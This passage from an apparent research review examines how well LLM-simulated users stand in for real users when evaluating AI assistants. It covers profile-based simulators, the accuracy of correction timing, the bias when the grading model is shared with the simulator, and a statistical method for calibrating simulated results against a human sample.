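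*RealUserSim* (2026) bases its simulator's instructions on real behaviour instead. It uses a language model to extract 7,275 profiles from more than 14,000 WildChat conversations. According to *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), which compares its own method with this one, each profile contains demographic details, commands about how to behave and examples of what the user wrote. The profile then goes into the simulator's prompt. In a test on 600 conversations, profiles raised the rate at which simulated users matched real ones from 24.2% to 45.3%, averaged over five kinds of behaviour.

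On τ-bench, six simulator models with these profiles lowered the assistant's success by 3.2% to 3.5% on average and revealed three kinds of failure that did not appear with cooperative customers. If ordinary simulators are too easy, the change is in the right direction, but it doesn't show that the new success rate is closer to the rate with human users. A simulator can also lower the rate by imitating users badly, as the specialised models did in Zhou and colleagues' study. People who chat with ChatGPT may also behave differently from customers seeking refunds.

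### When a simulated user should object

Some simulated users have to notice mistakes as well as make requests. Those in *TellOnce* correct coding agents, which store the corrections as rules for later tasks. The simulator objected at 95% of the moments when a real researcher had made a correction, and 86% of its corrections came at such moments, giving an F1 score of 0.906 for deciding when to object.

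That second figure depends on how often people correct the agent. Real corrections made up 45% of the test points, probably far more than in everyday work. If the simulator kept the same error rates and a person corrected the agent at only one point in ten, about 64% of the simulated corrections would come at the right moments.

Where a researcher had made a correction, the simulated user expressed the same preference only 67% of the time. For example, if a researcher objects to leftover debugging files but the simulated user objects to the length of the summary, the simulated user has objected at the right moment, but the agent will learn the wrong rule.

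The main experiments avoid this problem by giving the simulated users invented preferences, so the right rule is known. On one set of tasks, agents using the new method broke these preferences 34.7% of the time, compared with 73.6% for the best alternative. However, the same model, GPT-6 Luna, played the users, checked the agents' work during the tasks and scored the violations afterwards. It wasn't told which method it was scoring, but the agents may still have learned to satisfy its interpretation of the preferences. A test with real users' preferences would have to deal with both problems.

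### Correcting simulated results with a human sample

Researchers don't have to choose between simulated users and real ones. They can run many tasks with simulated users, repeat a random sample of them with people, and use the differences to correct the total, much as others have calibrated digital twins. If *f* is a simulated result, *y* is a human one, *N* is the number of simulated tasks and *n* is the number that people also do, the corrected average is

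$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - f_i)$$

Suppose an assistant succeeds in 78% of 1,000 tasks with simulated customers. On 100 of those tasks, it succeeds 76 times with simulated customers and 62 times with people. The correction is −14 points, so the estimated success rate with people is 64%. The correction removes the simulator's bias even if the simulator is poor, provided the 100 tasks are a random sample.

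A poor simulator saves little money, though. A refined version of the method gives the simulated results less weight when they are less informative. If *N* is much larger than *n*, its variance with the best weight is approximately

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu) \approx (1-\rho^2)\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(y)}{n}$$

where *ρ* is the correlation between simulated and human results. With a correlation of 0.9, 100 people give as precise an estimate as about 526 would without any simulation. With 0.7, they are worth about 196 people, and with 0.2, roughly the Columbia twins' average, only 104. The correlations in *SimulatorArena* can't go into this formula directly because they compare averages over many conversations, which are less noisy than single results.

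The people in the sample also have to resemble the people the claim is about. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the right correction would have been +0.6 points for speakers of Standard American English and −10.6 for speakers of AAVE. A company that sampled only Standard American English speakers would conclude that its simulator needed no correction.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a simpler check for tests of assistants. Developers can compare many assistants using simulators, then have people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. Developers should report whether the assistants rank in the same order with people as with simulators. If they also use human conversations to improve the simulator, they should evaluate it on different ones. Otherwise the simulator may match those conversations but not how new users behave.

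Agreement between several simulators is weaker evidence than agreement with real users, because simulators can share the same faults. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports twelve studies run for companies with simulated users. The main conclusions mostly held when the researchers changed the model in selected cases. In one study, about 98% of simulated customers thought an introductory subscription offer was a good deal, but only 51% would subscribe, and the recurring payments were the main reason for refusing. The researchers sensibly treat such results as ideas to test on people.

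*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) makes a similar distinction for social science, between exploring ideas and confirming claims about people. Researchers can use simulated answers to explore ideas after improving the prompts or the model until the answers look human. But answers that look human can still give a wrong estimate in a new study. To confirm a claim about people, researchers need human data from that study, a statistical correction for the difference between simulated and human answers, and a clear statement of the assumptions behind it.
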